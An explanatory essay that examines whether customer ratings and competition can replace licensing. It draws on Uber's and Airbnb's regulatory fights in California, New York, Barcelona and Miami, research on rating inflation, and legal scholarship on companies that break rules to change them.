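# Can market competition be trusted to reject unlicensed providers? The record of ride-hailing and short-term rentals, and what it suggests for AI services

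## What a licence does, and how Uber and Airbnb entered without one

A licence is official permission that a person or business must have to offer a particular service lawfully. Governments require one from doctors, lawyers, electricians, taxi drivers and hotel keepers, and they can fine or shut down anyone who trades without it. From about 2010 several American start-ups grew very large in urban transport and short-stay lodging, while many of the people working through them held none of the licences required of taxi firms and hotels. Uber lets passengers summon a car with a phone, and Airbnb lets people rent out rooms and whole homes to travellers. Both are platforms, meaning companies that use an app or website to match customers with drivers or hosts and take a share of the price.

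Regulators in many cities told Uber and Airbnb to stop, but the companies mostly carried on. Their record bears on an old claim that a licence does less than it seems to, because customers avoid providers they cannot trust and go to reputable competitors instead. The claim matters again now that AI services do work the law reserves for licensed people.

### Why governments require licences

The usual argument for a licence starts with what buyers cannot check. A passenger at the kerb cannot tell whether the driver has a conviction for assault, whether the brakes work, or whether an insurer will pay after a crash. A government could instead punish bad drivers afterwards, so the case for a licence depends on waiting doing too much harm. Under the EU's 2006 directive on services, a member state may require prior authorisation only if the scheme does not discriminate, an overriding public interest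 justifies it, and no milder measure would do, in particular because a later inspection "would take place too late to be genuinely effective". The passage appears in the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment on Uber, *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017). The directive excludes transport, so taxi rules need not meet this test, but it is a fair statement of why anyone would check people in advance.

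California's legislature had a blunter reason, having found that many unlicensed limousine and shuttle operators drove without insurance or unsafely and competed unfairly with operators who obeyed the rules. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses such carriers, reports this finding in its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013).

A transaction can also harm people who took no part in it. An uninsured driver who hits a cyclist harms someone who had no chance to choose a better driver. Economists call this kind of outside harm a negative externality. The commission made this point when it wrote that carrying passengers on public roads has "safety impacts for third parties and property". In lodging, the outsiders are neighbours who share a stairwell with new strangers every few days, and tenants looking for a long let in a building that has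 filled up with tourists. Customer satisfaction is not evidence about this kind of harm, because customers don't bear it.

Some licences serve to hold down the number of providers. In New York and some other American cities, a taxi that picks up passengers on the street must carry a medallion, a transferable permit that the city issues in limited numbers. Officials say such caps limit traffic and protect drivers' incomes, while sceptics say they favour the licensed businesses already in the market. The economist George Stigler argued in the early 1970s that any industry with enough political power will use the state to keep newcomers out, an idea that became known as regulatory capture. Aswath Damodaran, a business professor at New York University, made a similar argument about taxis in 2014, when Uber was expanding. He told reporters that regulators were there to protect a monopoly and that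 their background checks did not make him feel safe in a cab. Nancy Koehn of Harvard Business School disagreed, pointing to the railways, which people loved "until engines exploded and trains crashed". MPR News' *As Uber expands, it asks cities for forgiveness instead of permission* (2014) reports both views.

Taxi codes typically contained both driver checks and caps on the number of taxis. A background check establishes a fact about the driver, and any number of drivers can pass it. A medallion is one of a limited number of permits and establishes nothing about the driver. A careful person with a sound car and a clean record still cannot work a New York street without one, and the high prices that medallions fetched before ride-hailing brought them down reflected the value of being allowed into the market. Passengers therefore lose some protection when their driver is unchecked, but not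 when a checked driver lacks a medallion. Uber's defenders talked mostly about the caps and its opponents mostly about the checks, though they were often describing the same code.

A rule can also shut newcomers out by accident. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of fire exits. Everyone may agree that a rented room needs a way out in a fire, but the inspection system is designed for a 500-room hotel whose staff can meet the fire chief. It has no sensible way to inspect the home of someone who works during office hours and lets a spare bedroom ten days a year. Hotels benefit from this barrier even if nobody intended it.

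### From licensed limousines to private cars

Uber began taking bookings in San Francisco in July 2010 under the name UberCab. It broke with the rules less at that point than its later reputation suggests, since it sent luxury cars with licensed drivers and the new part was booking and paying by phone. Within three months the state commission and the city's transport agency ordered it to cease and desist, saying it was running a taxi company without a licence. The law review article *Design Thinking* (2017) reports that Uber dropped "Cab" from its name, kept operating and, having just raised $1.25 million, hired lawyers, who argued that it was a referral service, much as Expedia refers travellers to airlines. By the end of 2010 the regulators had accepted this argument and let Uber operate without registering.

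Small carriers did not usually get that far. In the third quarter of 2010, 44 limousine, shuttle and bus companies received fines totalling $52,250, or under $1,200 each on average, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Investigations Result in Enforcement Actions and Fines Imposed on Various Limousines* (2010). The commission also had telephone service cut off for three limousine firms that had no permits and ignored its orders. California's legislature had provided for this in law because carriers at the time found their customers through advertisements and calls. A company that took bookings through an app could not be cut off from its customers this way. Uber's users also defended it, starting a petition titled *Let UberCab be Uber* against the 2010 order.

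When Uber arrived in New York in May 2011, the Taxi and Limousine Commission permitted it, because a limousine company with licensed drivers fitted the existing rules. In 2012 Uber began letting passengers hail yellow taxis through the app. The commission threatened drivers who accepted these rides with heavy fines and the loss of their licences, and Uber withdrew the service. By April 2013 the commission had decided to allow it.

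The real break with licensing came from Uber's competitors. By 2012 Lyft, SideCar and a smaller company called Tickengo were offering rides in San Francisco with ordinary people driving their own cars. The California Public Utilities Commission sent cease-and-desist letters, which the companies ignored. On 14 November 2012 it cited Lyft, SideCar and Uber and fined them $20,000 each, mostly on safety and insurance grounds (*CPUC Cites Passenger Carriers Lyft, SideCar, and Uber $20,000 Each*, 2012). The companies had filed no evidence of public liability cover or workers' compensation insurance, had not enrolled drivers in the state programme that reports on driving records, and had not tested them for drugs. Uber's fine showed that whatever truce it had reached in 2010 no longer held.

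Uber first lobbied the commission to shut down rivals that offered rides in private cars. Uber changed course once the commission signalled that it would write new rules. In January 2013 the commission offered settlements that let the companies operate while it wrote those rules, and Uber signed one and began offering private-car rides too. Law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry use the term "regulatory entrepreneurship" for businesses whose plans depend on changing the law. Uber seems to have adopted its plan partly because it saw Lyft offer these rides without being stopped.

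The permanent rules followed on 19 September 2013, and their effect depended largely on how the commission classified the app companies. California cities regulated taxis, which could pick people up on the street. The state regulated "charter-party carriers" such as limousines, which could carry only passengers who had arranged the ride beforehand. The commission classed the app companies with limousines, reasoning that passengers arranged a ride beforehand by downloading the app, accepting its terms and entering a location. It declined to set a minimum wait, although Washington State required fifteen minutes' notice and an international association of regulators had proposed thirty. A car could therefore arrive three minutes after a request and compete directly with taxis without being subject to any city's taxi cap.

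For these companies the commission created a new category, the transportation network company, defined as one that uses an app or platform to connect passengers with drivers in their personal vehicles. The company, not the driver, had to hold a permit. It had to run criminal background checks, train drivers, and enforce a zero-tolerance policy on drugs and alcohol. CBS News listed car inspections and insurance of $1 million per incident among the 28 rules. The commission set no limit on the number of cars. In effect, California kept the safety requirements of taxi regulation but dropped the controls on entry, and other states copied this approach.

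San Francisco's transport agency thought the safety half had weakened too. Its director objected in *Comments to the Proposed Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations* (Reiskin, 2013) that the commission was handing enforcement of critical safety rules to the companies it regulated. The objection is serious because a platform earns money on every driver it admits. But the state could withhold the permit, and in January 2016 the commission found Rasier-CA, the Uber subsidiary that ran the private-car service, in contempt.

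### Airbnb and New York's thirty-day rule

Airbnb had an easier start. San Francisco had banned short-term rentals since 1981, but Airbnb operated there for six years until the city legalised them in 2014, limiting the number of days and requiring hosts to register. The city had trouble enforcing registration, and housing activists, neighbourhood groups and hotel unions then collected signatures for Proposition F, a stricter measure that would have let neighbours sue over violations. Airbnb spent $8 million opposing it and sent hosts and guests door to door, and voters rejected it in November 2015.

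New York was less accommodating. A 2010 state law made it illegal to let a home in a building with three or more units for less than 30 days unless the permanent resident stayed there too. Hosts could not apply for a licence to avoid the ban, which left paid short stays to hotels and to hosts who remained at home. Airbnb offered, unsuccessfully, to collect occupancy tax from its New York hosts. The state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, demanded the names and addresses of hosts. Airbnb challenged the demand in court and won because the judge agreed that it was too broad. The company then handed over anonymised records in response to a narrower demand.

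The New York State Office of the Attorney General's *Airbnb in the City* (2014) is based on those records and covers January 2010 to June 2014. The office concluded that 72 percent of the listings broke state or city law, or more than 25,000 of some 35,000, according to The Forward's *75% of New York Airbnb Listings Are Illegal*. Airbnb's business in the city had nearly doubled every year since the ban. Investigators projected revenue of $282 million for 2014, according to Courthouse News' *Report Says Most Airbnb Rentals in N.Y.C. Illegal*. Commercial operators, as opposed to residents with a spare room, accounted for a disproportionate share of the units.

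Airbnb's spokesman replied that so many rules applied to New York homes that nobody could make a "blanket statement" about their legality. He had a point, because the 72 percent was the attorney general's reading and no court had reviewed the listings individually. But the office used the company's own records, so the scale is hard to dispute. Even after the publicity, two housing organisations counted more than 51,000 listings in 2015 and judged almost 30,000 of them to be whole apartments offered in apparent breach of the law, according to The Habitat Group's *Report Finds More Than Half of NYC's Airbnb Listings in 2015 Were* (2016). The two counts differ in method and period, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Neither shows whether guests knew their bookings were illegal, which we would need to know to judge what customers will tolerate.

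### The claim to be a technology company

Uber and Airbnb both argued that the licensing laws for carriers and hoteliers did not apply to them, because they owned no cars or rooms and supplied software that introduced people to one another. This defence helped them even where it eventually failed, because a company with a plausible argument that a rule does not apply to it can keep trading until the dispute is settled. Barcelona's taxi drivers sued Uber in October 2014, and the EU's highest court did not rule on what sort of service Uber provided until December 2017.

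Uber told the California Public Utilities Commission that it was an internet service and that state and federal law barred the commission from regulating such services. It argued that Google had not become an electricity company by writing PowerMeter, an app that showed households how much electricity they used, and that Uber had likewise not become a transport company by writing an app for rides. The commission replied that Google collected no money through PowerMeter, whereas Uber collected the fare, kept a share and passed on the rest. It considered Uber essentially a limousine firm's dispatch office, and said that the means of booking a ride did not change what the ride was. It also worried that if a limousine driver used Uber's method of charging, the limousine's insurer might refuse a claim on the ground that the car was no longer operating as a limousine, and Uber would say that it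 was only an app. The commission therefore gave Uber 30 days to prove that it had $1 million of cover per incident for those trips as well.

A federal judge in San Francisco was harsher about Uber's claim to be a technology company, in a case about whether drivers were employees, not whether they needed licences. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant Uber Technologies, Inc.'s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2015), the judge wrote that by Uber's reasoning Yellow Cab was a technology company because it dispatched taxis by radio, and John Deere was one because it built lawn mowers with robots. The judge concluded that "Uber does not simply sell software; it sells rides", and quoted a post on the company's blog in which its chief executive said Uber was "rolling out a transportation system in a city near you". The same post explained that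 Uber changed its name in 2010 because San Francisco's letter had complained that "UberCab" amounted to marketing the business as a cab company.

The European case began when Elite Taxi, an association of Barcelona taxi drivers, sued Uber for unfair competition because neither the company nor its non-professional drivers held the licences that the city required. The Spanish court asked the Court of Justice to classify the service. The classification mattered because EU law protects an "information society service" from most national restrictions but does not give transport the same protection. An information society service is one that a company provides for pay, at a distance, by electronic means and at the customer's request.

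The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with Uber that putting a driver and a passenger in touch is in principle a separate service from driving, and that taken alone it would count as an information society service. But Uber also selected the drivers, set at least the maximum fare, took the payment before passing on the driver's part, and could exclude drivers over their conduct or their cars. Without the app, those drivers would not have been carrying passengers, and the passengers would not have found them. The court concluded that Uber had "decisive influence" over the rides and that the app was an integral part of an overall service whose main component was transport, so each member state could regulate it. The court did not itself order Uber to get a licence, which remained a matter for Spanish law and the court in Barcelona.

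Two years later the same reasoning helped Airbnb. A French association had complained that Airbnb was acting as an estate agent without the professional licence required by French law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence* (2019), sets out how Airbnb differed from Uber. Hosts and guests had many other ways to find each other, some of them long-standing. Nothing in the file showed that Airbnb set or capped the rent, and it did not choose the hosts. The court therefore classed Airbnb as an information society service, and France could not enforce its licence rule because it had never notified the European Commission of it. The ruling did not affect the rules that bind hosts.

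In America, Airbnb relied instead on the Communications Decency Act, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post. In 2016 San Francisco made it a crime to collect a fee for booking an unregistered home. Airbnb challenged the law, but that November the judge thought the challenge unlikely to succeed, because the city was punishing the company for taking money on unlawful bookings, not for publishing advertisements. Within weeks Airbnb was offering to cooperate on registration. Judges on both continents focused on what a company controlled and what it was paid for, and gave little weight to whether it used software.

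### The 2015 fight over a cap in New York

By 2015 Uber's cars in New York fell under the city's licensing system for hired vehicles, and the city wanted to limit new ones. In July Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration backed a bill to cap the growth of Uber and similar services at 1 percent for a year while officials studied their effect on traffic. The mayor cited congestion, but Uber accused him of acting for the yellow taxi industry, whose medallions were losing value.

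Uber spent $3 million on advertising against Mayor de Blasio. According to Engadget's *New York City halts its plan to slow down Uber* (2015), it ran television spots claiming that the bill would destroy 10,000 jobs and added a "De Blasio" feature to its app, which showed riders a map with no cars on it. Other advertisements accused the mayor of ignoring minority passengers in the outer boroughs, who struggled to find taxis. On Monday 20 July, taxi drivers rallied at City Hall in support of the cap. On Tuesday, the city comptroller, Scott Stringer, opposed the cap and said the study should come first.

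That same day the council's speaker, Melissa Mark-Viverito, telephoned de Blasio, who was at a conference at the Vatican. She told him that she had the votes to pass the bill but was losing support and wanted another way out. Within hours Uber's director of public policy in New York sent the deputy mayor leading the talks an email with only a subject line, which offered a conversation that evening. The two sides met on Wednesday in an office opposite City Hall, to avoid being noticed, and settled. This account comes from the Associated Press story in Insurance Journal (2015).

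The city dropped its proposed cap for the length of a four-month study, and the council vote planned for that Thursday never took place. Uber agreed to share far more data on its rides, move towards making more of its cars accessible to disabled passengers, and contribute money to the region's transit network. When the mayor said he could still bring the cap back, Mark-Viverito angrily told reporters that the council alone decided what it would vote on. The city stopped issuing most new licences for for-hire cars in 2018, so the deal gave Uber only three years of growth without a cap.

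Bradley Tusk, who advised Uber during the fight, said in Kellogg Insight's *How Uber Took Manhattan* (2017) that the aim was to win in New York and so discourage what he regarded as bad regulation elsewhere. He thought Airbnb had "misplayed" the city, and that other places had copied New York's restrictions as a result. His interviewer, the Kellogg economist Nicola Persico, pointed to Uber's strong user base in the city. Politicians could see that a great many voters liked the service. But the cars at issue were licensed, so their popularity is weak evidence that New Yorkers would have been content with unlicensed drivers.

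### Two questions in one

Market competition can reject unlicensed providers in two ways. Customers can turn them away, but only if they know that a licence is missing and care enough to pay more or wait longer for someone who has one. Licensed rivals can also outcompete them by offering better service or a lower price, even if no customer ever asks about a licence. But if obeying the rules makes a licensed firm much more expensive, it may lose even customers who prefer a licensed provider.

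New York's illegal apartments bear on the first question, since guests booked them in large numbers, perhaps without knowing they were illegal. The competition between taxis and private cars in San Francisco bears on the second. It was uneven from the start because the rules limited how many cabs taxi firms could put on the street, so even a firm that passengers preferred could not simply have added cabs to meet demand.

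## The case that competition can replace the licence

The case against licensing usually starts with the cap that kept San Francisco's taxi firms from adding cabs. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, made that case to the Wall Street Journal in January 2013, saying the taxi trade had so much corruption, cronyism and regulatory capture that anyone who asked for permission, even to do something legal, would "never get it", because officials saw no upside in giving it. Techdirt's *Uber's CEO* quotes the remark.

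Kalanick was defending a licensed service at the time. In another part of the interview, which Econlib (2013) reprints, he pointed out that the state licensed every limousine company Uber worked with. But his argument also applies to unlicensed drivers. If a licensing office exists to protect taxi firms, customers learn nothing about a driver from its refusal to license him, and they lose nothing by riding with a driver who has no licence.

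### Why its holders distrust the licensing office

Koopman, Mitchell and Thierer (2015) make the fullest version of this case in *The Sharing Economy and Consumer Protection Regulation*, written for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours lighter regulation. They explain why they expect officials to side with the firms they license, even without bribes. A cap on taxis is worth a lot to each taxi owner and costs each passenger a little, so only the owners organise. Officials depend on the firms for knowledge of the trade, and some later work for them. Firms can also complain in public, which tempts officials to placate them.

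Their main example is New York, which had 12,799 licensed cabs in 2006 and 21,000 in 1931, when about a million fewer people lived there. They also think well-meant rules can weaken competition. New York and Washington each required all their taxis to be one colour so that passengers could spot them. A passenger at the kerb then can't tell a careful company's cab from a careless one's, so a company gains little by being careful.

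Tom Slee, a critic of the sharing economy, questioned the claim that licensing results from industry capture. In a passage that a reader posted under the Techdirt article, he asked why every town he had visited licensed taxis and guest houses when neither trade had a global cartel to demand it. Capture can happen one town at a time, so his question doesn't refute the claim, but it does suggest that many towns had a similar problem to solve. Koopman and colleagues accept that cities began regulating taxis because passengers couldn't judge them, but argue that this justification has since faded.

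On this view, even an honest licensing office learns little about drivers. It examines them when they enter the trade, and once they have passed they have less reason to drive well. The licence also doesn't show passengers whether a driver is excellent or barely passed. Mercatus Center's *A Disruptive Innovation Like Uber Is Not 'Spontaneous Deregulation'* adds that studies of licensing rarely find that it raises quality, while the cost of entry is obvious, since a New York medallion once sold for more than $1 million.

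Licences also leave customers with fewer people to hire. Peter Blair of Harvard and a co-author studied a 2019 New Jersey law that required pool contractors to hold a licence. Customers on a home-repairs website became 16 percent less likely to find anyone legally allowed to do the job, according to Reason Foundation's *Occupational licensing undermines some of the value of technological innovation*. That figure measures lost choice but not the quality of the remaining contractors.

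The medallion price reflects the cap on the number of medallions, not the driver checks. Regulators also run continuing checks, such as the California programme that reports on driving records, in which Uber and its rivals had failed to enrol their drivers.

### How a platform does the sorting

Platforms offer an alternative to licences for dealing with a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad, so they will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then keep them off the market, leaving the bad ones, called lemons. Akerlof's possible remedies included licences, guarantees and brand names. In *How the Internet, the Sharing Economy, and Reputational Feedback Mechanisms Solve the "Lemons Problem"*, Thierer, Koopman and colleagues (2016) argue that platforms now supply such remedies better than governments do.

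Before admitting a driver, Lyft checked criminal and driving records and sent an experienced driver along for a trial ride. The app records the route, so the passenger can see whether the driver took a long way round. Robbery is less attractive because nobody needs to carry cash and the company knows who both people are. Afterwards the passenger and driver rate each other out of five stars. Lyft never again matched a passenger with a driver they had given three stars or fewer, and a driver whose average fell below 4.6 risked removal.

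Other platforms added protection against failed transactions. eBay refunds buyers whose goods never arrive, and it holds back payments to new sellers until they have shown they can deliver. Airbnb insures hosts for up to $1 million of damage by guests. Its software gives each reservation a "trust score" and flags odd patterns, such as a host and guest who keep booking each other, perhaps to build up fake reviews. About 80 employees followed up on suspicious cases.

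A platform pays for all this because it takes a share of every transaction. Passengers who have a frightening ride may stop using the app, and the company then loses its cut of their later trips, whereas a taxi regulator loses no income. According to the Mercatus reply, a passenger who gives an Uber driver a poor rating gets a prompt request for details, which few people would expect from a taxi commission.

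In a policy paper that Kalanick posted in April 2013, Uber (2013) explicitly offered its own protections in place of a licence. It said it would introduce unlicensed drivers wherever a competitor had used them for 30 days without direct enforcement. It promised $1 million of insurance per incident and background checks stricter than any local regulator's. These protections could substitute for much of what a taxi licence does, but protecting its brand was not Uber's only reason to offer them, since California had fined the company five months earlier, partly over insurance.

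The Mercatus paper keeps a role for law. It relies on insurance, contracts and suits for damages after an accident, and objects to rules that try to prevent every conceivable accident in advance. Where licensed firms complain that newcomers escape the rules, it would relax the rules for everybody, which it calls "deregulating down".

### Inflated and manipulated ratings

Several of these steps depend on ratings, and nearly everyone now gets a high one. Almost 90 percent of trips on UberX, Uber's private-car service, received five stars in Chicago in early 2017. That might just mean the drivers were good. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) found a way to tell whether high ratings reflect good work, using a large website where employers hire freelancers.

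On one freelancing site, the share of freelancers who received the top score rose from 33 to 85 percent in six years. For ten months the site also asked employers for a private score that neither the freelancer nor later employers could see. Private scores fell while public ones for the same jobs rose. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the person again, 28.4 percent had publicly given four stars or more. The researchers also trained a model to predict the stars from the wording of early reviews and applied it to later reviews. The wording had grown more positive, but the stars had risen much more, and the researchers attribute more than half of that rise to lower standards.

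Their explanation is that employers dislike giving bad scores, because the freelancer may complain or because they don't want to hurt someone's living. Once most people have five stars, a four does real damage, so employers become more reluctant to give one and the average rises again. When the site started showing employers the private scores in anonymous batches, those scores began to rise too. The researchers conclude that ratings systems "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance".

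Dishonest ratings add to the problem. Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2019), in *Service Quality in the Gig Economy*, cite evidence that hotel owners post good reviews of their own hotels and bad ones of their neighbours'. Even a platform with a brand to protect may have a reason to tolerate inaccurate ratings. In the mathematical model in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025), keeping ratings accurate costs the platform money, and the platform can gain by letting them drift upwards while good and bad sellers trade side by side. This result is theoretical, but it fits earlier evidence that inflated ratings increase sales.

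Thierer and colleagues concede that determined users will find a way round any system, but argue that the fair comparison is with what customers had before, and that competing platforms will keep improving. Airbnb handled about two million reservations before a guest ransacked a host's home. It responded by adding staff, a 24-hour helpline and the first version of its insurance. In 2013 it had about six million guests and paid 700 host claims. That rate is very low, but it counts only damage to hosts that Airbnb agreed to pay for and leaves out harm to guests or neighbours.

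They also respond to a Harvard Business School study which found that nonblack Airbnb hosts charged about 12 percent more than black hosts for an equivalent rental. They say that differences in location may explain much of the gap and that existing discrimination law can deal with the rest, but that law relies on the state rather than competition.

There has been some progress on rating inflation. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) describes a randomised trial by Garg and Johari on a freelance site, in which labelling the top score with words like "the best I have ever hired" made raters noticeably less generous. But in *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), Garg and Johari note that inflation largely remained after eBay and others changed their systems to protect buyers from retaliation, and caution that fixes that work at first may wear off.

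A better defence is that an inflated score can still pick out the worst providers. Under Uber's 2017 rules in Chicago, a driver whose average fell below 4.6 got a warning, and a second one below 4.5. Below 4.4 Uber suspended the driver, who could return after a training course but faced permanent removal if the score stayed down. The cut-offs were this high because almost every trip gets a five. Single ratings are noisy. Athey and colleagues found that the rider's identity explained about 30 percent of the variation in ratings, and the driver's identity under 5 percent. But Uber averaged up to 500 ratings for each driver, which cancels out much of the noise.

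Athey and colleagues used phones in the cars to measure driving independently of riders' opinions, recording speed, hard braking and whether the driver was handling the phone. Drivers improved after a warning, even the first one, when removal was still far off. Those whom Uber removed had driven measurably worse than average, according to *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance* (Savchuk, 2025), an account of the research from Stanford's business school.

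The researchers then compared UberX drivers with licensed taxi drivers booked through the same app. The taxi drivers had taken a two-week course and passed an exam. The UberX drivers braked and accelerated more gently, while the taxi drivers handled their phones less and took quicker routes. The 2019 draft rated UberX slightly better overall, but the published version, *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, calls the two "comparable". When the three authors finished the draft, one of them worked for Uber.

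This is the best evidence for the Mercatus view, and good evidence that the course and exam did little for driving quality. It can't show that ratings alone would be enough, because the UberX drivers had also passed a check of their criminal and driving records and had to show insurance. Passengers mostly take the driver the app sends, so the company does the sorting, acting as a kind of private licensing office that examines its drivers continuously and earns money whenever they work.

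### What the view predicts, and what it needs

If this view is right, unlicensed providers stay in business only if customers find them good enough, and dangerous ones lose business without anyone fining them. Licensed firms should have to improve or shrink. Some of this happened. After Uber and Lyft arrived, taxi operators in most cities launched their own apps, according to *Spontaneous Deregulation* (Edelman and Geradin, 2016), the article that the Mercatus reply was answering. Survival alone is weak support, though, because an unlicensed provider might also survive by being cheap, or because customers don't know what they are missing. The phone data from Chicago are more useful because they measure quality separately from popularity.

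For competition to replace a licence, customers must also be able to judge quality. Edelman and Geradin, who coined "spontaneous private deregulation" for platforms' habit of ignoring rules, are less hostile to the practice than the Mercatus reply implies. They accept that ratings may work as well as a taxi licence, since the risk of an unsafe car seems modest in most American cities, but note that few people would accept heart surgery from an unqualified practitioner. A passenger notices hard braking on every trip but can't see a lapsed insurance policy. The risk of a rare disaster is even harder to judge, since a driver who has not yet crashed may have a perfect rating.

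Ratings take time to identify bad drivers, even when passengers can see the faults. Uber could not suspend a driver for low ratings until the driver had at least 75 rated trips, and riders rated only about 30 percent of trips, so a bad driver might complete about 250 trips before being suspended. A licensing exam, by contrast, can stop a bad driver before the first passenger but may never detect one who gets worse after passing.

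Switching also has to be easy. Passengers with two apps on their phones can change in seconds, but competition can improve ratings only if there are several platforms. If only one is left, unhappy customers cannot switch, and the platform has less to lose from damage to its brand. Removal from a platform is also a narrower penalty than losing a licence, because a platform can bar a driver from its own app but not from the trade.

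Finally, competition can replace the licence only if customers bear the harm themselves, and often neighbours or other road users bear it instead. Edelman and Geradin's example is fire-safety equipment in short-term rentals, which many guests would give up for a lower price. The Mercatus paper proposes leaving such cases to insurance and the courts, which helps only if the person at fault is insured or can pay. It cites a 2014 poll in which 93 percent of economists agreed that letting Uber and Lyft compete with taxis without restrictions on prices or routes makes consumers better off. The question, however, specified competition "on equal footing regarding genuine safety and insurance requirements", so the economists were endorsing an end to controls on prices and routes while safety rules stayed in place.

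## The case that operating without a licence forces bad rules to change

A city can keep capping its taxis however well drivers score on ratings or phone data, because officials set the rules, not passengers. Some legal scholars therefore judge unlicensed businesses by their political effects as well as their commercial success. When a company opens without permission, people can try something an old rule forbids, and officials then have to decide whether the rule is still worth enforcing.

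### Businesses that plan to change the law

The law professors Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, use the term only when changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Most companies lobby, but a carmaker that fights a new emissions rule is defending a business that was already legal. A regulatory entrepreneur starts a business that may not survive or become profitable under existing law. The term applies to a line of business rather than a whole company. Google's search engine was plainly legal, for example, but its self-driving cars could not become a viable business unless states allowed them on their roads.

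In a draft of the same article, Barry and Pollman (2016) add that a company can get what it wants without a change in the law if a regulator credibly promises not to enforce the rule.

They say such a company usually starts trading without waiting for permission and argues that lawmakers never had its technology in mind. A motivated founder, they say, can often create a legal grey area this way. The company then grows as fast as it can, so that a ban would anger many voters by the time officials try to impose one. Commentators call this becoming "too big to ban". When New York's attorney general told the fantasy-sports companies FanDuel and DraftKings to stop in 2015, both pointed to their hundreds of thousands of players in the state.

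Finally, the company asks its users to complain. After Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to cease operating, Uber gave its customers in the state the contact details of the official involved, who spent a weekend answering hundreds of angry emails. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. It is not known how much the emails and the lobbyists each contributed to that decision.

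### Where the strategy works

Not every business can do this. Barry and Pollman think it suits companies that can add users cheaply, reach them directly and appeal to both rich and ordinary people. Rich users help because American laws are more likely to change when high earners want the change. Ordinary users have more sympathetic stories, so Airbnb's San Francisco advertisements showed hosts who rented out space to pay for childcare or support their parents. Hosts also have their own money at stake, and one pro-Airbnb campaigner told Splinter that they would fight anyone "taking food off my plate". A company with data on where its users live can also send each complaint to the right legislator, as Columbia Business School's *When Customers Become Lobbyists* notes about Uber.

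The kind of law a company breaks matters as much. A company can treat a modest civil fine as an expense, but executives worry about prison. Several states make it a felony to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, and Barry and Pollman say this has made mobile-payment companies more cautious. State and local rules are easier to change than national ones, because campaigns cost less and the company can choose where to fight first. When Portland, Oregon, resisted, Uber opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in Portland's suburbs, and the mayor complained that Uber had "surrounded us".

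Courts are a much less promising route to changing the rules than councils. The music-sharing service Napster gained users from the publicity of the record industry's lawsuit, but those users did not help it when it lost. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, lost in the Supreme Court, lobbied Congress without success and went bankrupt. In AIER's *Which makes the world go round, entrepreneurs or institutions?*, a researcher who co-wrote a study of rule-breaking founders warns that focusing on successes hides the many ventures that the law destroyed.

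### Kang's defence of open defiance

Pollman and Barry mostly describe the strategy, and they see both harm and good in it. Michael Kang goes further in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), arguing that the lawbreaking can itself be useful to a democracy. He borrows from Eduardo Peñalver and Sonia Katyal, who wrote about squatters and civil-rights sit-in protesters whose trespasses led lawmakers to rethink property rules. Kang doesn't claim that Uber had the protesters' moral standing, and he notes that it had wealthy backers. He thinks the cases are alike in the information that the lawbreaking produces.

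Kang begins with the obscurity of many licensing rules. Taxi owners know about a cap on taxis, but passengers have never had a reason to think about it. If a newcomer asks for permission, officials can refuse before any voter has tried the service, and no one will miss it. If the newcomer opens anyway, voters form an opinion of the service, and officials must enforce the old rule, rewrite it or let it lapse while those voters watch. Kang calls the result a "quasi-referendum". Its value doesn't depend on the company winning, since voters may decide they want the rule.

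Miami is his model case. Miami-Dade County required passengers to book any hired car other than a taxi at least an hour ahead, and set minimum fares for those cars at more than three times the taxi rate. Neither rule gave passengers any information about the driver. Uber started operating anyway, put more than 10,000 drivers on the road, and paid their fines and impound fees.

In January 2016 Jean Monestime, the chairman of the county commission and a former taxi driver, sponsored a bill that Uber said would force it out. Uber emailed its customers and asked them to write to their commissioners. Within days Monestime withdrew the proposal, and a bill that Uber supported won a preliminary vote by 10 to 2. The best evidence in this case for Kang's view is that the county went on to drop much of its old regulation for taxis as well as for Uber, which benefited the established firms too.

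Austin's voters, by contrast, kept a rule that Uber and Lyft opposed. In December 2015 the city council voted to require fingerprint checks of ride-hailing drivers, which taxi firms already carried out. Uber and Lyft forced a public vote, lost it by 56 to 44 percent in May 2016, and left the city. Kang points out that few residents relied on the apps, most told surveyors they managed without them, and smaller companies willing to fingerprint their drivers filled the gap. He thinks the process worked as it should, because the public considered the rule and kept it.

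In a footnote, though, he adds that Uber and Lyft later persuaded the Texas legislature to override Austin's rules. This deserves more weight because, although Texas legislators also answer to voters, the override undid the result of a referendum in Austin.

### Why the scooter companies lost

Electric scooter companies are a useful comparison because they copied Uber's method closely and still failed. Bird and Lime rent out scooters that riders find with an app and leave in the street when they finish. The companies put scooters in many American cities without permission, and within a year of launching had reached 125 cities and more than 10 million rides. When Santa Monica moved to regulate them, the companies switched off their scooters there and urged riders to email officials and rally outside City Hall.

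Local governments limited and impounded the scooters anyway, and faced much less backlash than Uber had stirred up. The companies then tried to repair their reputations, and when Uber itself began renting scooters, it did not repeat its old tactics.

Kang gives several reasons. Scooters lay across pavements, so people who never rented one had to step round them. Riders had no unpopular incumbent like the taxi trade to compare them with, and the companies had no large group of drivers whose income depended on the outcome. Rapid growth was evidently not enough, which supports Kang's claim that the public has a real say. But the harm to people who didn't use scooters was also unusually easy to see, because a pedestrian notices a scooter on the pavement at once, whereas a cyclist learns that a driver has no insurance only after a crash.

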